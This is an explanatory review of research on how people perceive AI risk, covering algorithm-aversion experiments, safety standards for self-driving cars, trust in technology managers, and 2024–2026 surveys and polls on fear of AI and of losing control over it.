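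A follow-up with 816 online participants varied how much control people had over a model's forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles can remove at most about a ninth of a 17.5-percentile error, so people who cared only about accuracy should have valued the larger limits much more. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not particularly want more of it. Alternatively, participants may have expected to fix the model's bad forecasts without working out how little 2 percentiles would help.

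In a third study, 818 people completed one round of forecasts and then chose a method for the next. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model without changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to use its forecasts unchanged. Having had some control apparently made people think better of the model. However, the people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate theirs would have been.

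Later researchers have reproduced the main result with other tasks. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, asked 157 German students to forecast share prices. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people recruited online to forecast demand for rental bicycles. In both studies, letting participants make limited changes raised the share who chose the algorithm by about 25 percentage points.

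Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a much smaller effect. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the same kind of test ranks as in the original experiment. They chose between forecasts from an algorithm and from another person, and the researchers told them the two were equally accurate on average.

| Study | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm when they could not adjust it | Chose the algorithm when they could adjust it |
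|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Own forecasts | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Own forecasts | 47% | 70% (by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles) |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Own forecasts | 44% | 69% (by up to €5, on an average price of €100) |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecasts | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bicycles) |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's forecasts | 66% | 73% (by any amount) |

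Much of the difference is probably due to what people could choose instead of the algorithm. In the first four rows, people who rejected the algorithm kept full control over their forecasts. In Zurich, they had to let someone or something else make the forecast either way, and most were happy to let the algorithm do it. In a supplementary study, the original researchers also found that the option to make adjustments raised the share of people choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, almost the same increase as for an algorithm (46% to 69%). People evidently want some control over forecasts whether they come from a person or a machine.

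Other ways of involving people have worked less well. Gubaydullina and colleagues let one group decide how much weight the algorithm should give to market sentiment, but not change the resulting forecasts. In that group 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% when people had no influence, but with only about 50 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants graphs of how their model used temperature, time of day and other factors. The share choosing the model rose only from 60% to 64%, which could also be due to chance. Participants saw the graphs once, before forecasting, and many may not have studied them. Still, being able to change the result clearly had a larger effect than seeing how the model worked.

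The Zurich experiment shows that people can feel in control without being in control. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in them (48 on a 100-point scale, compared with 41 for those who could not), but their changes tended to make the forecasts less accurate. They were also less likely to correct a forecast with a large error than one with a small error. Nobody told them during the experiment how accurate the forecasts were, so they could not learn which ones needed correcting. Many people who supervise automated decisions at work also lack this feedback.

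Aversion to algorithms is not universal. In the 2015 experiments, most people chose the algorithm if they had not seen it perform. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people in a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not reproduce the finding that people generally use human advice more than algorithmic advice.

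These experiments are good evidence that a small amount of control makes people more willing to rely on an imperfect system. But none of them measured perceived risk, and participants could lose at most a few dollars, so it is less certain whether control would have the same effect with a system that might kill them.

### How much safer self-driving cars must be

With self-driving cars, the risk is a fatal crash rather than a lost bonus. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China about how safe the cars would have to be. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the results.

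The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, then presented various levels of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Respondents said whether each level was easy or hard to accept. For each type of vehicle, the researchers plotted the share of people who accepted a risk against its frequency. They then found the frequencies that the same share would accept for the two types, without asking anyone how many times safer a self-driving car should be.

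In South Korea, half of respondents accepted a risk of about 1 death per 100,000 people a year from human-driven vehicles. For self-driving vehicles, half accepted a risk of only about 1 in 450,000, so by this measure self-driving vehicles had to be about 4.5 times as safe. Across several levels of acceptance, the ratio averaged 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, which the researchers summarise as four to five times as safe. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

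These ratios are more informative than the risk levels behind them. South Korea's actual rate of road deaths was about eight times the rate that half of respondents would accept from human drivers, yet South Koreans continue to drive, so people evidently tolerate more risk than they call acceptable in a survey. Few people have a good sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 450,000. The interviewers recruited people in parks, shopping malls and similar places, so the samples do not represent either country.

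Two further experiments in the same series suggest that the higher standard for self-driving cars is only partly explained by people losing control of the steering. Students in China (292) and South Korea (273) imagined being a taxi passenger. Half imagined a human driver and half a self-driving car, each with the average safety record of human drivers. Passengers don't steer either kind of taxi, but the students still considered the risk less acceptable in the self-driving one. On a 10-point scale, Chinese students rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.7 for the self-driving taxi and 5.4 for the human-driven one. They also reported less trust in the self-driving car (5.4 against 6.4) and much more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0).

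The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in acceptability was linked to trust and how much to fear. Lower trust accounted for about 0.5 points of the 0.7-point gap, and they detected no contribution from fear. The Korean results were similar. When the Korean students rated their willingness to ride, however, fear accounted for about 1.2 points of a 1.5-point gap, compared with 0.4 for lower trust. Dread may therefore affect people's willingness to ride in a self-driving taxi more than their judgment of whether its risk is acceptable. The researchers randomised the type of driver but not trust or fear, so some students may have reported low trust because they already found the risk unacceptable.

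In a final study, 120 Koreans considered a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average human driver. They trusted it about as much as the earlier group had trusted the human-driven taxi, and found its risk about as acceptable. But their fear and dread were still higher, at 5.4 compared with 3.5 for the human-driven taxi. If this result holds more widely, the public could accept a machine as safe enough and still be afraid of it.

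### Trust in the people who manage a risk

When people can neither control a hazard nor avoid it, they depend on whoever manages it, so their judgment of the risk depends partly on whether they trust those managers. A taxi passenger can refuse the ride, but people who live near a nuclear plant can't check its cooling system, and few people can inspect an AI model.

Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain, an idea known as the asymmetry principle. He gave college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant near their community and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news generally had a much larger effect than good news. A likely reason is that accidents and lies are specific events that people notice, whereas a year of safe operation produces no news. Distrust can also perpetuate itself, because people who avoid an organisation never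 have the good experiences that might change their minds.

One piece of good news did raise the students' trust substantially: a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down. The board would provide institutional rather than personal control, and that control would not depend on the managers' goodwill.

Much of the later work on trust comes from Michael Siegrist, the psychologist who had earlier criticised averaged ratings. He studies social trust, meaning people's willingness to rely on those who manage a technology. Michel and Siegrist (2026) explain in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* that people tend to trust institutions that share their values and use that trust as a shortcut for judging a technology's risks. Siegrist's earlier work with George Cvetkovich suggests that people rely on this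 shortcut most when they know little about the hazard. For example, someone who cannot evaluate a reactor design can still form an opinion about whether the regulator cares about public safety.

Timothy Earle and Siegrist distinguish this kind of trust from confidence. For them, trust rests on a judgment that someone shares one's values or has good intentions, while confidence is an expectation, based on experience or evidence, that things will happen as they should. A parent may be confident that a chatbot will answer homework questions correctly because it has done so all year, but not trust the company that runs it to look after their child's interests.

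A failure directly weakens confidence, because confidence depends on past performance. Trust based on shared values can survive a failure, because people who believe that a manager means well may blame bad luck. On this account, the asymmetry principle applies more to confidence than to trust. The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion fit this account reasonably well. People lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake, perhaps because they could not credit the algorithm with good intentions.

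Even that finding has exceptions. Michel and Siegrist describe an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which people acting as investors chose between a human fund manager and an algorithm. They showed no aversion to the algorithm and did not lose confidence in it after seeing it make a mistake. Germann and Merkle suggest that the participants cared mainly about returns and had no firm preference for a human or an algorithm.

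### Whether trust shapes attitudes or follows from them

People who distrust a technology's managers usually see the technology as riskier. Distrust may make them worry, but people who already dislike a technology may also distrust anyone who promotes or regulates it. In that case, trust would be part of the same general feeling that produces judgments of risk and benefit under the affect heuristic.

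Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon used British surveys on genetically modified food to compare a model in which trust in regulators affected how acceptable people found the food with one in which people judged the food first and their trust reflected that judgment. The second model fitted the data better. A general good or bad feeling about the food also accounted for much of the connection between trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit. However, the surveys could not prove which judgment people formed first.

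Poortinga and Pidgeon also reconsidered the asymmetry principle. In Britain, bad news about genetically modified food affected trust more than good news did, just as Slovic had found for nuclear power. But most British people already opposed the food, so bad news mostly confirmed what they thought. People with clear views, for or against, interpreted events in line with those views. Among people in the middle, bad news had a stronger effect than good news. The asymmetry therefore seems real, but it does not apply equally to everyone.

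A recent change in American opinion on AI is also hard to explain by people's experience of how well AI performs. Rutgers researchers asked Americans whether they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. The overall figure barely changed, at 46%. Supporters of both parties could use the same products, so the technology's record alone probably would not move them in opposite directions. Political loyalties are a more likely explanation, although the surveys did not test it. The respondents were online volunteers rather than a random sample, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but a reversal this large is harder to dismiss.

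The way trust is measured adds to the difficulty. Michel and Siegrist point to a study of AI doctors that measured trust partly by asking people whether the doctors were useful or useless, which is closer to a general attitude than to trust. A scale like that will predict acceptance of AI very well because it measures nearly the same thing.

### Trust and control in judgments of AI

AI fits awkwardly into Earle and Siegrist's scheme. People can build confidence in today's chatbots by using them, but a good record at drafting emails is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave. To judge such a system, people have to rely more on what they think of those in charge of it.

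*AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes surveys of a national probability sample of Americans, published in 2025 by Dror Walter and colleagues. Respondents judged scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. They viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they considered AI scientists less prudent. In particular, they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

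This complaint is more about carelessness than bad intentions. A scientist can share the public's values and still release something without foreseeing what it will do. If carelessness is the main doubt, assurances that AI developers mean well would not address it. People would need evidence that developers anticipate problems and can correct them, which is close to evidence of technical control.

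The researchers also considered whether AI scientists had a worse reputation simply because their field was new. If so, their reputation should have improved as AI became more familiar. It did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, though a year is a short time for such a test. Walter and colleagues found that opinion on AI was less divided by party than opinion on climate science or science in general. The reversal in the Rutgers surveys does not contradict this, because those surveys asked about a different kind of confidence and the two parties ended up about as far apart as they had started.

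Michel and Siegrist surveyed 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland in March 2025 to find out which uses of AI people will accept. Participants rated 17 tasks from 0 to 100 on how far AI rather than a human should be involved, how objective the task was, and how much risk an error would pose. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Preferred AI involvement | Perceived objectivity | Perceived risk of an error | Wanted no AI at all |
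|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 59 | 40 | 2% |
| Programming software | 62 | 62 | 52 | 4% |
| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 | 17% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 | 13% |
| Driving a car | 28 | 60 | 71 | 21% |
| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 52 | 53 | 18% |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 | 24% |

People wanted more AI in tasks they considered objective and less in tasks where they thought an error would be risky. Together, ratings of objectivity and risk explained about half of the variation in preferred AI involvement across the 17 tasks. Neither rating explains the preferences alone. Respondents considered medical diagnosis more objective than programming, but they wanted much less AI in it because a mistake could do more harm. They rated composing a song the least risky task but still preferred mostly human involvement. Because the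 analysis used task averages, it cannot explain why one person wants more AI than another.

To study differences between people, the researchers measured social trust by asking whether respondents believed information from AI providers, trusted the authorities to regulate AI, and expected those authorities to punish misuse. People with more social trust also trusted AI more, and people who trusted AI more wanted it more involved in the tasks. Once the researchers accounted for trust in AI, social trust had no significant direct connection with how much AI involvement people wanted. Their model explained 25% of the differences between people for the more objective tasks, but only 6% for composing songs and writing novels.

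Two explanations fit that pattern equally well. People may first decide whether to rely on companies and regulators and then extend that judgment to the technology, or AI enthusiasts may think well of everyone connected with it. Michel and Siegrist acknowledge that other models could fit the same correlations. Their scale for trust in AI included the statements "AI is trustworthy" and "AI is perfect", so it may also have measured general enthusiasm. The social trust questions combined companies with authorities, so we can't tell from the results whether people care more about honest developers or strong regulators.

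A separate scale measured distrust of AI by asking whether people agreed that AI can intentionally do bad things and that it can intentionally give wrong advice. Agreement did not significantly predict how much AI people wanted in the tasks. Michel and Siegrist suggest that people decide how much AI they want by considering whether it is competent, rather than whether it has bad intentions. A person might therefore fear that AI could turn against people and still be happy for it to forecast the weather. Surveys about everyday uses may not detect fears about losing control of more powerful systems.

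In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 34% of respondents would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole, but very few would let it make the final decision. Similarly, in the adjustable-algorithm experiments, people accepted an imperfect system more readily when a human could change its output.

In most of those experiments, however, the person who could adjust the forecast was also the person who would gain or lose from it. A job applicant can't adjust an AI's recommendation. If a manager reviews it, the manager gains control, and the applicant depends on the manager's competence and fairness as well as the software's. That review may not help much, since the Zurich participants were least likely to correct the forecasts with the largest errors.

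Using AI often does not seem to remove worry about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users were also more likely to say they understood the basics of how AI works (82%, compared with 59% of all adults), but they were hardly any better at judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, averaging 49% correct compared with 48%. Regular use may therefore make people feel more in control of AI without making them better at judging it.

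About three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people. Without disclosure, applicants may not know there is an automated judgment to challenge, although disclosure would not give them any say in the decision.

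## Where AI falls on the scales of dread and the unknown

The limited evidence suggests that AI stands out more for being unfamiliar than for being dreaded. Researchers have asked people to rate nuclear power on the same scales as bicycles, X-rays and dozens of other risks, but they have rarely done so for AI. The largest dataset that includes AI predates ChatGPT, and most other surveys leave out dread, controllability or both.

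### AI among other hazards

The Basel Risk Norms come closest to repeating the original 1978 exercise with AI on the list. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* reports that 2,360 people recruited online each rated 20 of the norms' 1,004 risks on nine scales much like the original ones, including dread and personal control. Another 1,506 people each judged how risky or safe 100 of the risks were.

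The article includes both AI and nuclear energy as items but does not report AI's ratings, so readers can't tell from it which one participants dreaded more. Participants finished the ratings on 10 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, when the words "artificial intelligence" may have brought to mind a film robot or a voice assistant.

The article does show that dread and the unknown are hard to separate across such a long list. Two components captured almost 80% of the variation in the nine ratings, but the first accounted for most of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component reflected dread and fatality, but it was also related to ratings of how new and how well known a risk was, at least as closely as the second component was. A new technology's scores for dread and for the unknown may therefore partly measure the same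 thing.

An older survey does rank AI against other hazards. Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, surveyed 3,000 Americans in June and July 2017. Respondents saw random pairs from a list of 100 hazards and compared the two on a quality such as worry. Friedman turned these choices into rankings. The table gives the ranks of ten hazards, with 1 the highest.

| Hazard | Worry | Disaster potential | Priority for prevention |
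|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| Car accidents | 10 | 13 | 48 |
| Pandemics | 23 | 22 | 37 |
| Nuclear meltdowns | 29 | 40 | 49 |
| Climate change | 46 | 61 | 38 |
| Smoking | 68 | 27 | 45 |
| Artificial intelligence | 90 | 97 | 88 |
| Bicycle accidents | 92 | 88 | 96 |
| Asteroid collision | 95 | 85 | 97 |
| Volcanic eruptions | 99 | 96 | 99 |

In 2017, AI worried Americans about as much as bicycle accidents did. Their low concern didn't extend to all computer risks, since cyberattacks ranked 19th for worry and third for long-term growth, on which AI ranked 75th. Many respondents probably couldn't think of a way that AI might hurt them. Heart disease ranked first for "disaster potential", so respondents seem to have judged how many people a hazard could kill in total, not whether it could kill them all at once. None of the comparisons concerned dread or control.

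A 2022 law required a federal assessment of global catastrophic risks, and RAND (2024), a US research organisation, examined six of them for the government: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* reports a public survey about the same six. Friedman's list included close counterparts of all six. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change ranked in the top half for worry, while AI, asteroids and volcanic eruptions were among the bottom 11. Americans at the time apparently saw an AI disaster as remote, much as they saw an asteroid strike.

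AI ranks much higher when the question names a familiar harm. Chapman University's annual *Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025) Compared* (2025) reports that 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. That is close to the figures for biological warfare (52.3%), air pollution (48.3%) and a collapse of the electrical grid (47.1%), and far above the figure for catching flu (19.3%). Some of this may be fear of a bad job market, since the share afraid of being unemployed rose from 30.1% to 44.6% in a year. This survey came eight years after Friedman's and asked a different question, so comparing the two can't show how much of the change is due to AI's progress and how much to the wording.

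### Generative AI beside phishing and malware

The most direct recent test is a study from Italy, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, 300 workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven digital hazards. They first rated how risky each hazard was, from 1 to 7. Five more ratings made up its dread score: whether its harmful effects were controllable, how many people were exposed, whether it was common or terrifying, whether it was fatal, and whether people took it on voluntarily. Another four made up its unknown score: how delayed its effects were, how new it was, how well workers understood it, and how well experts did.

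| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had the highest unknown score by almost a full point. The researchers place it in the quadrant for hazards that are both dreaded and unknown, which is where nuclear accidents are on Slovic's map. The claim about dread is weak, however, because AI's dread score was fourth of seven and only a little above 4, the middle of the scale.

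Generative AI's low score for perceived risk is also weak evidence that respondents considered it safe. Malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft are attacks, which are harmful by definition, while generative AI and internet browsing are tools that most people use without harm. Respondents could be expected to rate a tool as less risky than a crime. Generative AI scored higher than browsing, the other tool, on all three measures.

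Workers who dreaded generative AI more also tended to consider it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards, so dread explained about 22% of the variation in how risky they thought AI was. The equivalent correlation for nuclear power in Slovic and colleagues' data was 0.24. We can't conclude from this that dread matters more for AI, because the Italian score averages five answers, which reduces the effect of careless ones, and it includes fatality and control as well as dread.

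The question about whether a hazard's harmful effects were controllable is also ambiguous because it did not specify by whom. The answers may therefore mix personal, institutional and technical control. The published results give only the combined dread score, so the answers to this question cannot be examined separately.

The unknown score had almost no relationship with perceived risk (−0.05). *Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people about generative AI's power to blur the line between real and synthetic content. It found that unfamiliarity heightened fear of this power, while people who were comfortable with technology saw less risk. The two results seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. The Italian questions behind the unknown score were mostly about the hazard, such as whether it is new and whether experts understand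 it, while the other survey asked about respondents' own experience. A software engineer may think that nobody fully understands generative AI and still feel calm about using it.

### Different uses, different publics

The Italian workers read a definition of generative AI that named ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E among its examples. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of how they see self-driving cars, or an agent running unsupervised on a company's servers. Other surveys have used much broader definitions. *Topline questionnaire*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described harmful consequences of AI as "intended or unintended", so a single answer covered both misuse and accidents.

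Ratings of AI risk can depend heavily on the application. Michel and Siegrist's Swiss respondents saw far more risk in a mistaken diagnosis than in a badly composed song, and researchers in Germany have asked people about 71 AI scenarios. When researchers ask only about "AI", respondents' answers may differ partly because they have different uses in mind.

People also differ in how much AI worries them in general. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for distinct groups among 5,255 of the US adults whom Pew surveyed in August 2024. Six of the nine questions they used measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three covered excitement about AI, trust in it for important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

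Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer. It also assumes that, within a group, knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. A computer adjusts the group sizes and probabilities until they reproduce the real answers as closely as possible.

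Rafe and colleagues identified four groups. The largest, with 42.8% of adults, mostly answered "very concerned" to all six concern questions, and 68% of its members distrusted AI for important decisions. A second group, with 29.1%, was even more alarmed. A third, with 17.5%, mostly answered "somewhat concerned" throughout. The remaining 10.6% gave scattered answers, about half of them at the unconcerned end of the scale, and were the most excited about AI.

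Apart from that last group, people differed in how much they worried but hardly at all in what they worried about. No group, for example, was alarmed about job losses but calm about impersonation. This method would divide people into groups even if they varied continuously from calm to alarmed. The number of groups was also partly a matter of judgment. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried, but they rejected the five-group version because one group would have held only 1.5% of the sample.

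Groups that were more worried about AI also considered speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards worse problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to the social worldviews of cultural theory. A simpler possibility is that some people worry more about everything, or prefer to give strong answers in surveys. Sjöberg's model of perceived risk included general sensitivity to risk for much the same reason.

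The Italian researchers also found four groups, this time by combining dread and unknown scores for all seven hazards. Generative AI was the least familiar hazard in every group. But the groups overlapped heavily, averaging 0.10 on a standard measure of separation where 0 means on the border between groups and 1 means completely distinct. Labels such as "Vigilant Realists" and "Concerned Bystanders" make the groups sound more distinct than they are.

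The study by Rafe and colleagues cites the psychometric paradigm and describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but no question in its data measured either quality. Only two of the surveys in the table below measured both dread and controllability.

| Study | What respondents judged | Dread | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* | "Artificial intelligence", among 1,004 sources of risk | Yes | Yes, by the person exposed |
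| Carbone and colleagues | Generative AI, among seven digital hazards | Yes, within a combined score | Yes, by nobody in particular |
| Friedman | "Artificial intelligence", among 100 risks | No, but worry | No |
| Chapman University | AI replacing people in the workforce | No, but fear | No |
| GovAI | Harmful consequences of AI, among global risks | No, but likelihood and impact | No |
| Rafe and colleagues | Six specific concerns about AI | No, but concern | No |

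### One fear of AI or several

Psychologists have also built questionnaires to measure fear of AI itself, but they disagree about how many kinds of fear there are. *Revalidation of the Cyber Fear and Paranoia Scale* updated a 2014 questionnaire about threats from information technology and tested it on 433 adults. Factor analysis produced four factors, one of which combined worries about AI with worries about depending on digital technology. *Born to Fear the Machine?* uses a scheme in which anxiety about AI alone has four dimensions, including fear of losing control.

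Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found two dimensions in people's views of AI, perceived social risk and perceived social value, which worked against each other. This pattern looks like the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit that led psychologists to the affect heuristic.

Some of the disagreement comes from the range of topics each questionnaire covers. In a questionnaire about all of digital technology, people's answers about different AI harms tend to resemble each other more than they resemble answers about other topics, such as online tracking, so the AI questions form one factor. If every question is about AI, smaller differences between answers about job losses, privacy and loss of control become visible.

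The number of questions also affects how many factors a researcher reports. Suppose a questionnaire has two questions about losing work to AI and two about AI escaping human control. Answers correlate at 0.8 within each topic and 0.5 between topics. The strongest factor, general worry about AI, accounts for 70% of the variation. A second factor, which separates people who worry more about work from people who worry more about control, accounts for 20%. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a single question contributes. With four questions, each contributes 25%, so the researcher drops the second factor and reports a single fear of AI.

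Suppose the researcher adds a third question on each topic, and the correlations stay the same. The weaker factor now captures about 18% of the variation, which is more than the roughly 17% that each of the six questions contributes. Under the rule, the researcher keeps the factor and reports two fears, even though the respondents' opinions are the same in both versions.

Using the same scale for every question also makes the answers more alike, because a person who likes to choose "extremely" will do so throughout. A general dislike of AI will also raise every answer, whatever harm the question mentions. Pew's six concern questions shared a format, which may be one reason the answers were correlated.

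Both descriptions can be accurate. A person can worry more about AI than her neighbours do and still worry more about her job than about machines escaping control. SciTechDaily reports a University of Zurich study in which respondents clearly distinguished threats to human survival from present problems such as bias and misinformation, and were more concerned about the present problems. Pew's six questions covered only these more immediate kinds of harm, so the analysis by Rafe and colleagues could not have detected a separate fear of extinction or of losing control of AI.

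### What people name without a prompt

Mentioning AI in a survey gives respondents the idea that it might be a hazard. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities avoided this by asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years (*British Public Perception of Existential Risks*, 2024). An AI model categorised the answers and people checked the results. After weighting the sample to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI.

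It compared the results with a 2023 British poll by YouGov, in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Written down unprompted, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people who wrote their own answers gave three, while those who chose from a list seem to have picked about two. That alone should make the unprompted figures higher, as they are for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events. The unprompted figures were lower for AI and nuclear war, but for nuclear war this is probably because many people just wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately.

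Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why people are more likely to choose AI as a cause of extinction when it appears on a list. They may not think of it on their own but find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see from the list that it is an acceptable answer. The first explanation would mean that list-based polls partly create the concern they measure, and the second that open questions miss existing concern. Comparing the two kinds of poll can't show which explanation is right.

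The British figure is now more than two years old, and newer American ones are much higher. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks awareness of extinction risks, has asked a nearly identical question since December 2022. Rethink Priorities gives its early result for the United States as about 7%. A later report is titled *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk), and a further update by the Observatory puts the figure at 34%.

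A rise from 7% to 34% is too large to dismiss as chance, but the exact levels are uncertain. The 24% figure came from 300 members of an online panel, which gives a margin of error of about five points. Panel members may also come across AI more often than other Americans do. The two countries may differ too, so the British share could still be well below a third.

The question is also only a rough measure of awareness. The Observatory will count someone as unaware if they have read a great deal about AI risk but fill all three spaces with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change because they consider those more likely. It will count someone who writes "robots" after watching a film as aware. Naming a cause also doesn't show how likely a person thinks it is. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median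 answer was about 15%, but the most common one was about 1%.

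## What polls find about fear of losing control of AI

Pollsters find much more concern about AI when they ask people how worried they are about it than when they leave people to bring it up themselves. In four national US polls from September and October 2026, majorities thought that AI might destroy humanity, worried that it would harm people on its own, or said that it was developing too fast. The polls followed public warnings from AI company leaders and researchers. The size of each majority depended heavily on the question and the answer options.

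### The US polls of September and October 2026

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September (margin of error 2.2 percentage points). According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate.

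News outlets reported different totals for this question. Those three answers add up to 63%, the share who saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used that figure, while Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, and The Express Tribune both rounded it up to about two-thirds. A Chinese-language story from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), gave 78% because it also counted the 15% who thought the risk was real but small. Another 7% saw no risk, and the remaining 15% had no answer.

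CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models to do harm. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Associated Press and NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about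 competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked to choose between humans misusing AI and autonomous agents, 52% chose misuse, 33% chose autonomous agents, and 12% had no opinion. Only 3% trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, while 29% trusted them "not so much" and 45% did not trust them at all. Nearly half (47%) wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

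### Which kind of control the questions measure

The questions about survival and extinction don't specify whose control might fail. The CBS question about models acting on their own and Quinnipiac's option about autonomous agents come closest to describing a loss of technical control. Neither matches it exactly, because an agent could do serious harm on its own and still stop when an engineer told it to.

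The AP-NORC question about human control combines technical and institutional control, because it makes the government responsible for a goal that sounds technical. People can think keeping AI under human control is vital without believing the government can achieve it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measures institutional control fairly directly. It reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. AP-NORC also found that 39% of adults trusted neither major party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do the better job and 21% trusted the Republicans.

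"Human control" can mean everyday supervision of AI as well as preventing a takeover. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Most (81%) wanted both, 14% only the human, and 3% only the AI. Some of the people who told AP-NORC that human control was important may have meant this kind of supervision.

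Personal control hardly features in the autumn polls, although it came up when reporters spoke to respondents. The Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job went from talking about technical control to talking about personal control within a few sentences. He mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and then said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

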